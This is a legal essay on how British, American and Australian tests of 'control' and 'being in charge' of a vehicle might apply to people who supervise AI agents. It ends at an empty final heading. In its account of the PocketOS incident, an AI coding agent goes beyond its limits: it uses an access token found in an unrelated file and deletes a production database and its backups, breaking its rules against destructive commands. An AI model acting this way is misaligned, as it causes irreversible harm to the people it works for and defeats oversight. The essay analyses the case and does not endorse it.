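# Legal tests of control and the supervision of autonomous AI agents

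## What a legal test of control decides

A legal test of control sets the conditions under which the law treats someone as controlling a thing, a person or an organisation, and so imposes a duty or liability on them. Such tests appear in many areas of law. In Britain, a drunk person sitting in a parked car can commit an offence without driving, because they are "in charge" of the car. A military commander can be held responsible for the crimes of subordinates, an employer for an employee's carelessness, and a dominant shareholder for the way a company treats its other investors.

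The word "control" has a different meaning in each of these rules. The differences now matter in practice because companies give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal, choose their own steps and carry them out through software or machines. Often one individual, the supervisor, is assigned to watch the agent and can, at least on paper, approve, correct or stop it. Whether the supervisor controls the agent in law depends on which test a court applies.

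### Why responsibility follows control

The link between control and responsibility began as a moral idea, before any of these rules existed. In the usual version, which Matthias (2004) sets out in *The responsibility gap*, a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision, and has real alternatives to choose from. He then applies the idea to machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do in normal use, so it transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, and responsibility with it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is at fault, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer.

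People are less responsible for an outcome when they have less control over it. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would blame the technician, and society would bear the loss.

Another, forward-looking reason to tie liability to control is that the threat of liability can only change the behaviour of people who can do something about the harm.

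Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Courts often have to separate them, because they use tests of control for several purposes. A criminal court decides whom to convict, and since a conviction expresses blame, the prosecution must usually prove some personal failing as well as control. In a claim for compensation, the court decides who should bear a loss, and it may place that loss on an employer that did nothing wrong (vicarious liability). International courts use control to attribute acts, and can treat what an armed group did as the act of a state if the state controlled the operation. Judges in company cases use control to impose duties, such as a duty of loyalty on a shareholder with enough power to steer the board. A finding of control made for one purpose does not automatically apply to another, so an employer may have to pay damages for an accident even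 when a prosecutor has no case.

### Five questions for any test

Legal tests differ on whether a person must exercise control or only have it. Some require actual commands. Others require only the ability to control, even if it is unused, so a drunk person in a parked car can meet the test without having touched the ignition. Still others require only a legal right to control, as when an employer may direct an experienced employee's work but leaves the employee alone for years.

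A legal test of control has to identify what is being controlled. This may be a single act, a thing, a person or an organisation, though some rules instead concern who could influence a risk. The question is awkward for AI agents because someone may have complete power over the agent as a thing, since she can switch it off, but very little power over the particular step that caused the damage.

A legal test of control decides when a person must have had control, since control can change over time. An engineer who set an agent's limits on Monday may have no means of stopping it on Friday. The relevant time may be when someone set up the activity, when the harmful act occurred, or even afterwards, when a superior could still punish the wrongdoer.

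Legal tests of control differ in what the person must have known. Some require that the person knew what was happening, others extend to what the person should have known, and some forms of liability require no knowledge at all. Whether a supervisor knew or should have known often depends on what the screen displayed and whether anyone could have understood it in the time available.

A finding of control can have different legal results. A conviction falls on a named person, while damages more often fall on an employer or its insurer. Attribution treats an act as someone's own, and a duty binds the controller before anything has gone wrong.

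### Control and oversight

Laws and policies on AI often call for "human oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that oversight and control are different activities and that regulators have conflated them. They start from a definition of control in Edward Herman's 1981 study of corporate power: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In their own scheme, control consists of operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. Examples include a programmed limit on what the system may do and a human who can actually stop it. Oversight covers review after the event, together with policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. They use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight.

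Manheim and Homewood conclude that all preventive oversight depends on control. Software that flags unusual behaviour and alerts an employee provides oversight, but it prevents harm only if the employee can then exercise some control. Oversight without control can still be worth having where errors are easy to reverse. For example, a bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer soon enough can often undo it.

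The classification sometimes depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In the paper's example, an automated production line sends its products to a human inspector, who rejects the bad ones. If the line and the inspector form one system, the inspector is part of its controls. If they are separate, the inspector oversees the line from outside. The physical arrangement is the same in both cases and management decides how to describe it, so a court has good reason to look at what a supervisor could do and give less weight to the job title.

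A human in the loop may have very little control in practice. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person approves decisions that the process has already settled, which gives an appearance of oversight to something essentially automatic. They also doubt that anyone can usefully supervise changes to complex software in real time, because even its developers often do not understand what a change will affect. What counts for prevention is the ability to intervene: a real chance, given time, information and tools, to change what the agent does before harm occurs. (Writers on autonomous weapons have a similar concern when they demand "meaningful human control".)

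Their paper reviews concepts and reports no experiment, and no court has to adopt its vocabulary. It also doesn't settle who would be legally responsible when oversight fails, even if a company had met every condition they list for meaningful oversight.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues mainly that nobody has enough control over some machines to be responsible for what they do. The argument begins with the programmer of a conventional program, who writes every line, can inspect it at any moment and can explain each error. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights rather than lines of code, and people can only infer what it has learned by testing it. If the machine also keeps learning while in use, its behaviour depends partly on an environment that the programmer never saw. An autonomous agent also acts at a distance from its creator, who may not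 notice a fault until much later.

Matthias returns to the Mars vehicle, which now steers itself and learns from its own video images which kinds of ground are easy to cross. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the fatal decision rested on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias says cases like this make up the "responsibility gap", in which the traditional ways of assigning responsibility would punish people for things they could not control.

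Matthias considers having a human check the machine as a remedy. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis, but the system exists because no expert is available. More generally, he thinks humans cannot supervise a machine that has better information than its operator or works too fast for a human to follow.

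Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning during operation. Today's language-model agents usually run on a model whose training has ended, so that part of his explanation fits them less well. Their behaviour is also hard to predict for other reasons. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points to the mixture of inputs that shape what an agent does: the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model has generated, and whatever tools and other agents return.

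Philosophers disagree about whether the gap exists. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) sorts the literature into writers who accept it, those who accept it but think it can be solved, and those who reject it. He imagines a fully automatic car factory that runs only after a human presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car around it instead of halting. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they only executed a program that provided for adaptation. He also thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole outcome. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that autonomous systems need not produce a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

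The dispute looks somewhat different to lawyers, because a legislature can decide who pays without deciding who deserves blame, as in product liability and vicarious liability. Calderonio reports the complaint that such solutions avoid the core of the matter. They may be enough for an injured person who needs money, but they do less to prevent the next accident, since the person who pays may have had no means of preventing the last one. It is therefore useful to speak of an accountability gap both when the applicable rules make nobody answerable for a harm and when they make answerable only people who could not have prevented it.

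As the law stands, an AI agent cannot owe damages or stand trial, because AI systems are not legal persons. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from this point in its statement of 7 July 2026 on liability for AI harms. In Freshfields' summary, the Taskforce reasoned that the law must therefore allocate responsibility among persons. The Taskforce concluded that existing English law can generally do so. Its statement covers only private law and, according to the summary by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, only harms that nobody caused deliberately. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, was less confident in a discussion paper of July 2025. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*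 (2025) quotes its warning of "liability gaps", in which no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system does.

The Commission mentioned legal personality for AI as a possible but radical answer. Maritime law offers a loose precedent. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that a claimant can sue a ship itself and have a court seize and sell it, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They propose something similar for AI agents, especially those that outlive their owners. No such regime covers ordinary commercial AI agents today, so an injured person has to find a human or a company to sue.

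### Developer, deployer, user and supervisor

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an AI agent generally acts for some legal person. For each act, the law should be able to identify that person, the authority behind the act and whoever is liable for any resulting loss. The candidates for a typical agent are the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who builds the model into an agent and puts it into service; the user, who sets the agent's tasks; and the supervisor, an individual who watches the agent and may be the user or the user's employee. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for what this report calls the user.

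One company can hold more than one of these roles. When the roles are separate, the developer shapes the model's general behaviour, the deployer sets its tools and standing instructions, and the user sets its task and often its access to data. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that none of them has complete control over what the agent then does.

### A real case: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one those businesses relied on. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a detailed account that weekend, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

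It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system that programmers keep for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorized deleting volumes. Railway's system executed the command without asking for confirmation, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

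Deleting the volume also deleted the backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reported for Euronews, in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, that the outage lasted more than thirty hours and that Crane confirmed the recovery of the data on the Monday.

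PocketOS and Railway agree that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. According to Crane, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When he later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the word suggests, because a language model composes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not match the process that led to the command.

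PocketOS and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that PocketOS had no idea what the token could do, that Railway gave no warning, and that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens were available, including some for a single project, and that this one had access to the entire account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

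He also confirms that a deletion through Railway's dashboard could be cancelled within 48 hours, while the same deletion by direct command took effect at once, a difference few users may have noticed. Railway's technical documentation described the command as permanent, and an employee quoted that passage to another customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April. Crane does not say whether anyone at PocketOS had read the passage. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

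Anthropic was the developer here, Cursor's maker the deployer and PocketOS the user. Whoever at PocketOS started the agent was also its supervisor, to the extent it had one. Crane does not identify that person or say whether anyone was watching during the nine seconds. Railway fits none of the four roles, although a delay in its system would have left time to undo the command.

### A constructed case: one employee, forty agents

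The second case is invented. A company uses forty AI agents, which it bought from another firm, and assigns one employee to watch them. The employee can pause any agent at any time but did not choose how many there would be. Each agent sends three requests for approval an hour, or 120 in total, so the employee has an average of thirty seconds for each, with no time left to watch what the agents do between requests. The employee approves one request, the agent carries out the action, and a person who has no contract with the company suffers harm.

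No request for approval reached a human at PocketOS, but in the invented case the employee received one and approved it. The case leaves open how much the request disclosed about the action and whether the employee read it before approving, because some of the tests depend on what the person knew or should have found out.

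## Being in charge of a vehicle

The offence of being drunk in charge predates the motor car. In 1872 Parliament made it a crime to be drunk in a public place while in charge of a carriage, a horse, cattle or a steam engine. The same section punished ordinary public drunkenness, but the offence was more serious if the person was in charge of something dangerous or carrying a loaded firearm. Being drunk in charge has never required an accident. In *Brooks v Spasovski* (2004), the District Court of Queensland reviewed this history to interpret a similar Australian offence. It noted the usual explanation for the offence, which is that a drunk person in charge of something dangerous creates an obvious risk of an accident.

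### The three offences in section 5

Under section 5 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person commits an offence by driving, attempting to drive or being in charge of a motor vehicle on a road or other public place with more alcohol in their breath, blood or urine than the prescribed limit. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Road Traffic*, the breath limit is 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres, but prosecutors do not bring a case below 40.

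Lord Justice Taylor described the three offences as a scale in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Watkins* (1989), with being in charge at the bottom. Attempting to drive requires more than a merely preparatory act. The Crown Prosecution Service illustrates this with *Mason v DPP* (2009), in which a robber with a knife took a car as its owner was opening the door. When the owner reported the theft at a police station, an officer smelt alcohol on his breath and the police arrested him for attempting to drive. The court held that opening the car door was only preparation for driving.

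Someone accused of being in charge has a defence under section 5(2) if he proves that there was "no likelihood of his driving" while he was still likely to be over the limit. The court may disregard any injury to him and any damage to the vehicle, so a person who has just crashed may not be able to use the damage to prove that he would not have driven on.

### Who is in charge

The Act does not define "in charge", and no court has defined it exhaustively. In the 1950s Lord Goddard, then Lord Chief Justice, started from the idea that somebody must be in charge of every car in a public place unless its owner has abandoned it. A driver therefore stayed in charge until he handed the car to someone else. The District Court of Queensland lists some of the results in England. A driver half a mile from the garage where he had left his car was still in charge, and so was a bus driver who went off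 duty without handing over his bus. Another man was already in charge when the police stopped him three yards short of his vehicle.

*Watkins* gave the courts a more structured approach. *Behind Legislation* (Durant, 1989) reported the decision for readers in the haulage trade. Two policemen had found a drunk man in the driving seat of a car that was not his, with the engine and lights off. He was holding a bunch of keys, but there was no evidence that any would start the car, and the police never traced the owner. The magistrates dismissed the charges, but the High Court sent the case back because the magistrates could reasonably have found that he was in charge.

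The High Court distinguished people with an existing connection to a car from strangers to it. An owner, a lawful possessor or a recent driver is in charge unless he has given up actual control and there is no realistic possibility that he will resume it while unfit. Anyone else is in charge only if he has voluntarily taken actual control or the circumstances suggest that he is about to. The court considers where the person was, what he was doing, whether he had a key that fitted, whether he showed any intention to take control, and who else was in or near the vehicle. It may also consider other factors, and the answer is a matter of fact and degree.

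Most of these factors concern a person's power to drive, and only one concerns intention. The Crown Prosecution Service still uses part of Lord Goddard's approach. It advises that a person remains in charge until he has transferred control, for example by handing over the key, or has gone some distance away with no intention of taking control again.

### Sheldrake and the burden of proof

If the offence is meant to stop drunk people from driving, it seems odd to convict someone who was never going to drive. A defendant called Sheldrake raised this point when he appealed against his conviction. *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* (Glover, 2006) follows the argument through the courts. Sheldrake said that section 5(2) made him prove his own innocence, contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2003 the Divisional Court, part of the High Court, agreed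 with him because it considered the likelihood of driving to be the essence of the offence. A defendant therefore had only to point to some evidence that he would not drive, and the prosecution then had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The Director of Public Prosecutions appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, which reversed the decision in October 2004. A defendant now has to prove on the balance of probabilities that there was no likelihood of his driving. Lord Bingham relied partly on the fact that the Acts of 1872 and 1930 did not mention the likelihood of driving, and that Parliament added the defence only in 1956. He also held that, even if the rule interfered with the presumption of innocence, it was a proportionate response to the deaths and injuries that unfit drivers cause.

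The Lords also explained why being drunk in charge is wrong. Lord Carswell gave the example of an owner washing his car with the keys on him, who is in charge even if he intends only to clean it. He said a person over the limit "should take steps to put it out of his power to drive". Lord Bingham thought the rule was not oppressive, because the person can give the keys to someone else or go well away from the car. On this account, the wrong is keeping a power that one is unfit to use. Lord Bingham added that courts may have read "in charge" too broadly, but he left the question open.

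Glover also supports the result on what he calls the "licensing" approach. Someone who chooses to take part in a lawful but dangerous activity can be taken to accept certain conditions, including the burden of proving a defence. The approach suits driving well because drivers hold licences. The criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth had more sympathy for the person who has a few drinks and decides to sleep in the back of the car. They disagree about whether being drunk in charge is blameworthy in itself or only when the person might drive, and the wording of the Act does not settle the question.

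### Not intending to drive

The High Court in *Crown Prosecution Service v Thompson* (2007) had to decide how much weight to give a defendant's intentions. Late one evening in March 2006, the police found Thompson asleep across the front seats of a van in a supermarket car park in St Helens. The keys were in the ignition, the heater fan was running, the van was in reverse gear and its reversing lights were on, but the engine was off. His breath contained 106 micrograms of alcohol, about three times the limit.

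Thompson explained that he often slept in the company van for work and kept a home-made mattress and a sleeping bag in it, though he had not used them that night. He told the police he would go home in the morning. The magistrates believed that he had no intention of driving, either when he got in or when the officers woke him, and they acquitted him.

The High Court quashed the acquittal. Mr Justice Treacy accepted that intention could be relevant, but said it could not be decisive for a man who was far over the limit and planned to drive once he felt "alright". Thompson had no way of knowing when his alcohol level would fall below the limit, and he had called no expert to say when that would be. Lord Justice Hughes added that the magistrates should have considered the whole period during which Thompson remained over the limit, including the following morning. The court sent the case back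 to the magistrates to apply the right test.

Intention can still succeed as a defence if the evidence shows that the person would not have driven until he was actually below the limit. A sincere plan to wait until he feels better is not enough, because drink affects the judgment the plan depends on.

### Janman: the drunk supervisor of a learner

The closest parallel to the supervision of an AI agent is a case about a driving lesson. In February 2003 a woman with a provisional licence, which allows a learner to drive only under supervision, sped past a police car at a roundabout in Bognor Regis. Her partner, Darren Janman, sat beside her with 78 micrograms of alcohol in his breath. He told the police that he was teaching her to drive and was supervising her that night, and they charged him with being in charge of the car.

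The magistrates acquitted him. The prosecution had not produced his licence or shown that he had the driving experience the regulations require of a supervisor, so the magistrates regarded him as a passenger who had been drinking. They also thought the prosecution had failed to answer his claim that his partner could drive perfectly well without him.

The High Court in *DPP v Janman* (2004) disagreed with the magistrates on every point and directed them to convict. On Janman's role, which he considered first, Lord Justice May said that a person who in fact supervises a learner is her supervisor, whether or not he is qualified. His lack of a qualification might lead to some other offence.

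Lord Justice May held that, in any normal circumstances, the person supervising a learner is in charge of the car, because that is why he is there. The learner can be in charge too. Lord Justice May drew on *Langman v Valentine*, a 1952 case in which a woman used the accelerator and footbrake while the man beside her had one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the handbrake. Lord Goddard had said that the man could not be *the* driver but could be *a* driver, since two people can control a car at once.

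That left the defence that Janman was not likely to drive. For this purpose, "driving" includes what a supervisor might have to do if the learner got into difficulties, so seizing the wheel for a moment would be enough. The prosecution argued that driving also included telling the learner how to move the car, if the supervisor could reasonably expect her to obey. Lord Justice May accepted the prosecution's general argument but did not deal separately with instructions. He also cited a Scottish case, *Williamson v Crow* (1995), in which a husband admitted that he would straighten the wheel when his wife steered the wrong way. The husband lost because he had to show there was no likelihood of his driving, and he had accepted that he might take control as a last resort.

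Janman's defence relied entirely on his partner's skill as a driver. The High Court held that a learner's competence will not normally be enough for this defence, absent "extraordinary facts". The law requires learners to be supervised because it does not regard them as competent to drive alone, and the supervisor is there to take over. A supervisor therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that a particular learner did not need supervision.

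The defence can still succeed. In *Sheldon v Jones* (1969) a husband was supervising his wife's driving from the front passenger seat, with another passenger between his knees. Just before a collision he tried to reach the brake with his foot but could not exercise effective control. The magistrates found no likelihood of his driving. The appeal court let the finding stand, although the Lord Chief Justice said he might have decided differently.

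The High Court decided *Janman* in January 2004, nine months before the Lords' ruling in *Sheldrake*. Janman then only had to raise the defence, and the prosecution had to rebut it. He lost even under that more generous rule. A supervisor in his position today would have to prove the defence.

### Actual physical control in American law

Many American states use the phrase "actual physical control" for a similar purpose. Alabama makes it an offence to drive a vehicle, or to be in actual physical control of one, while impaired. Carson (2021), in *My Car Is My Designated Driver*, explains that Alabama's courts weigh all the circumstances, such as where the person sat and where the key was. They look for "exclusive physical power, and present ability" to direct what the vehicle does. The vehicle need not be moving or even working. An Alabama court convicted a man who sat behind the wheel of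 a broken-down vehicle while another vehicle towed it, because he was guiding it and using the brakes.

Carson argues that this test would cover the passenger of a fully autonomous car. She probably does not drive the car, any more than a taxi passenger drives the taxi, but she can tell it where to go, and a person who could direct the car's movements retains control of it. To avoid a charge, she would have to enter the destination while sober and later sit in the back, and the car would have to set off without her doing anything. Even then, she could be charged if the car let her change the route or override the system. Only a car that locked her out of the controls, for instance after a failed breath test, would clearly protect her.

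This is a prediction from cases about ordinary cars, and the word "exclusive" gives the defence something to work with. If software is steering, the passenger's power over the car is arguably shared. The point would matter less in Britain, where *Janman* allows two people to be in charge at once. Carson does not defend the result. She thinks it irrational to punish someone for a driving task that she does not perform, and proposes an exemption for people in fully autonomous cars. (Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has since created a limited immunity for the person in a self-driving car.)

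Alabama law also treats the remote driver of an automated commercial truck as the truck's operator. Carson concludes that the state could prosecute a drunk remote driver who had never entered Alabama. The supervisor of an AI agent usually works remotely too, from a screen.

### Asleep on Autopilot

Drivers have already tried to use automation as a defence. In 2018 a Tesla driver passed out on the San Francisco Bay Bridge with a blood alcohol level more than twice the legal limit. When he woke, he told a highway patrol officer that he had not been driving drunk because the car was "on autopilot". That November, a *Fortune* article cited by Carson reported that police had arrested a man they found asleep in a Tesla in Autopilot mode. California Assemblymember Pellerin has said that such incidents are becoming more common in and around her district, though she gave no figures.

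These cases are harder in California than in Alabama because California's drink-driving statutes refer only to a person who "drives". The Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis, *AB 2502* (2026), explains that this requires "volitional movement" of the vehicle, meaning the person intentionally caused it to move. Being in actual physical control of a stationary car is not enough. The movement may be slight, and a court can infer it. One court did so in upholding the conviction of a man who was sitting alone in a car on a freeway, with the engine running, more than a mile from the nearest on-ramp. A front passenger who grabs the steering wheel can also be driving.

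The Senate committee's staff thought that a person in the driver's seat who steers, accelerates or intentionally does anything else to move a partly automated car would probably be driving. They thought the case of someone in the back of a fully autonomous car who never touched a control would be much harder.

Pellerin's bill, AB 2502, would have made clear that a person using partial automation is driving. It first covered automation up to level 3 on the engineering profession's scale of 0 to 5. At level 3, the system drives but may ask a human to take over. The Senate replaced the levels with a description. A person would be driving if she intentionally set a vehicle in motion using "driver support features" that require someone to supervise the vehicle and to steer, brake or accelerate when safety requires it. The definition excluded features that need no supervision and never ask a person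 to take over.

The governor vetoed the bill on 27 September 2026, after it had passed its final votes in August by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 79 to 0 in the Assembly, according to CalMatters' legislative record, *AB 2502* (2026). He agreed with its aim but objected that it left "driver support features" undefined. Police and courts might have had to settle complex questions about a car's software before they could say whether a drunk person was driving. He added that existing law had been sufficient in the incident behind the bill, which ended in a conviction.

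The veto left the law unchanged. Under the bill, a person would have counted as the driver if the system relied on them to supervise it. The governor's objection would apply even more strongly to AI agents, because a company can change how much supervision an agent needs by editing its settings.

### Fitness and position

Section 5 does not apply to software, and no court has extended "in charge" to the supervisor of an AI agent. The test is still worth trying out on such a supervisor because, unlike most liability rules, it requires the person in control to be fit before anything has gone wrong. Janman would have been guilty even if his partner had driven perfectly.

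For the same reason, the test does not make a person responsible for everything the vehicle does. Janman was convicted for his own condition, and the conviction did not make him responsible for his partner's speed. A similar rule for AI would make it an offence to supervise an agent while unfit to do so, but it would not determine who pays if the agent deletes a database.

Fitness would also be harder to define for a supervisor of AI agents than for a driver. The law sets a numerical limit for alcohol, and a machine at the police station can measure a driver's level. A supervisor is more likely to be unfit because she is tired, untrained or responsible for too many agents at once, and there is no accepted limit for any of these. A legislature could set one, such as a maximum number of approvals per hour, but it would have to justify the figure.

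The rule's main weakness is that it depends more on a person's position than on what she could usefully do. In *Brooks v Spasovski*, a very drunk man had spent the afternoon telephoning his family to collect him. He sat in the driver's seat of his car, threw his keys down and fell asleep. The Queensland court accepted that he did not intend to drive but still convicted him. Lord Bingham's answer was that such a person can hand over the keys. That works for a motorist at a pub, but an employee cannot as easily hand back a task her employer has assigned. Glover's licensing argument is also weaker for employees, because it depends on a free choice to take part in the activity.

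*Sheldon v Jones* points to the opposite problem. The section 5(2) defence may help a supervisor who can show that there was no likelihood of her taking over because she had no practical means of doing so. The person least able to prevent harm would then have the best defence, and a company would have little reason to give its supervisors working controls.

### When the agent outperforms its supervisor

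If a rule requires someone to watch an AI agent, the rule already assumes that the agent may go wrong. This reasoning, drawn from *Janman*, partly answers a supervisor who argues, much as Janman did about his partner, that she need not be ready to take over because the agent writes better code than she does and has made no serious mistake for months. The agent's good record should not cancel the requirement, especially since a long run without errors is likely to make her less attentive.

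The analogy depends on a law that classifies the learner as not yet competent and requires someone to sit beside her until she passes a driving test. There is no general equivalent for AI agents. When a company chooses to appoint a supervisor, no legislature has declared the agent unfit to act alone, so a court would have to find the purpose of the supervision elsewhere, perhaps in a contract or a job description.

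Taking over must also improve the outcome. An experienced driver can see the car drifting towards a ditch and reach the handbrake. A supervisor who knows less than the agent may be unable to tell a mistake from a clever solution, and may make things worse by stepping in. Matthias raises this objection to human checking, and *Janman* does not answer it. If anything, the decision adds to the problem, because it treats an unqualified person as being in charge.

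However, an agent can be better than its supervisor at a task and still make errors that she would recognise at once. It takes an expert to improve a piece of code, but far less expertise to see that nobody asked for a storage volume to be deleted. The reasoning in *Janman* applies best to errors of this kind, provided the supervisor has time to stop them, and applies poorly to cases where only the agent understands what it is doing.

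### The two test cases

Whoever started the agent at PocketOS resembles the recent driver of a car. By analogy with *Watkins*, that person remained in charge until he or she gave up actual control, even if nobody was looking at the screen during the nine seconds. Crane's complaint that PocketOS did not know what its access token could do would make little difference, since the man in *Watkins* could be in charge even though his keys might not have fitted the car. But the person in charge at PocketOS would not be liable under this test, because being in charge is an offence only for someone who is unfit, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone at PocketOS was.

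The employee with forty agents is in charge of all of them, because the company assigned her to watch them and she can pause any of them. Her qualifications are irrelevant. Her approval of the harmful action moves her further up the scale, because it resembles the intentional act that sets a car moving under Californian law. Her workload alone may also make her unfit in the relevant sense. In that case she would be the one who had committed the offence, even though the company chose the number of agents. The company could reply that it had put her in charge, as a car owner does by handing someone the keys.

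## The user-in-charge of a self-driving vehicle

The offence of being drunk in charge is based on the assumption that a car needs a human driver. When a car can drive itself, the person in the front seat may still be able to take the wheel, but she has no reason to watch the road. If the software broke the speed limit, few people would want to convict her. The Law Commission published three consultation papers on automated vehicles before making its final recommendations in January 2022 (Milligan, 2024, *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). Those recommendations formed the basis of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which splits a driver's responsibility between a person in the vehicle and one or two organisations. Most of the Act is not yet in force.

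### When a vehicle drives itself

Under section 1, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if one of its features is meant to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can use that feature to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

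A car that steers itself along a motorway but needs a human to watch it for safety fails the monitoring condition, so the human remains its driver. Milligan explains that Parliament wanted people to be able to rely on an automated feature without monitoring it, and rejected a "halfway house" in which they must scrutinise the driving and step in. Someone who has not been driving is likely to struggle to take over at short notice.

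Under the test, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the government must set at or above that of careful and competent human drivers. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The result depends on place and conditions, so the same car might pass on a dry motorway and fail on a snowy lane.

Passing the test does not change anyone's liability unless the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, also authorises the vehicle. The authorisation specifies how to switch each feature on and off, where and in what conditions it may operate, and whether it needs a user-in-charge.

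### What the user-in-charge answers for

A user-in-charge is an individual who is inside an authorised vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while a relevant feature is switched on (section 46). In the older cases, a person with the power to drive could be in charge even if she did not use it. The Act gives a person in that position a legal status and an immunity.

Section 47 provides that a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, including its use of signals and lights. The immunity can continue after the vehicle returns control. If the vehicle creates a situation that leads to a collision and returns control a moment before impact, the user-in-charge is not guilty unless her own driving after that fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

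In other respects section 49 treats her as the driver and as driving the vehicle, so she needs a licence and must stay sober. The wording seems to make a drunk user-in-charge guilty of driving over the limit, rather than of being in charge of a vehicle while over the limit, so she would not be able to use the defence that there was no likelihood of her driving.

The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, explains that the user would have to stay awake, in the driving seat and able to take over in the time allowed. She would not have to look at the road and could use a built-in screen that switches off when she must take over, but she could not use a mobile phone. Under section 49, moving to the back while the feature is still on does not release her from a driver's duties.

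The Act also makes the user-in-charge responsible for deciding to switch the feature on. Section 54 creates an offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state, if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user at that moment.

Section 48 sets out four situations in which the user-in-charge loses her immunity. One concerns unpaid tolls, and another concerns the position of a vehicle she has parked or chosen to leave. She also loses it if the feature is running outside its authorised places or conditions because she deliberately interfered with the equipment or knew that someone else had. An honest mistake about where the feature may operate does not remove her immunity.

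The remaining situation involves a transition demand, a signal from the vehicle that she must take control by the end of a set time, called the transition period. Her immunity ends when that period ends. Section 7 therefore requires the government to make rules about the demand. The demand must be one she can perceive, and the period must be long enough for her to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert her again at the end, and deal safely with the situation if she still does not respond. If the car breaks this last rule and an offence results, her immunity returns.

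Section 51 places most of the burden of proof on the defendant, as the House of Lords did in *Sheldrake*. To rely on the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. If she says that the car failed to cope after the period ended, she need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The best evidence on these points is the vehicle's own data, which a company will usually hold. Section 14 mentions public authorities and businesses such as insurers as possible recipients of data, but not the defendant.

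### The authorised entity and the licensed operator

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or individual with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. It will often be the manufacturer or the software company. It must be of good repute, competent and financially sound. The UK government says the entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay penalties and redress.

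Software has no state of mind, so the Act uses a substitute for a driving offence. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a human in control, assuming nobody could prove anything about that human's state of mind. The government may then suspend or withdraw the authorisation. According to Milligan, the government may also order redress for road users who suffered loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. A court does not convict the entity of careless driving in the user's place, but the entity can commit a separate offence by giving false safety information or withholding information it should have disclosed.

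Some vehicles will not need anyone on board who can drive. Their journeys must have a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives as examples keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns. It would be a crime to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. The offence extends to anyone who causes or permits such use.

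Compensation is handled differently. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim directly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured cyclist does not have to work out who was in control.

### One journey, minute by minute

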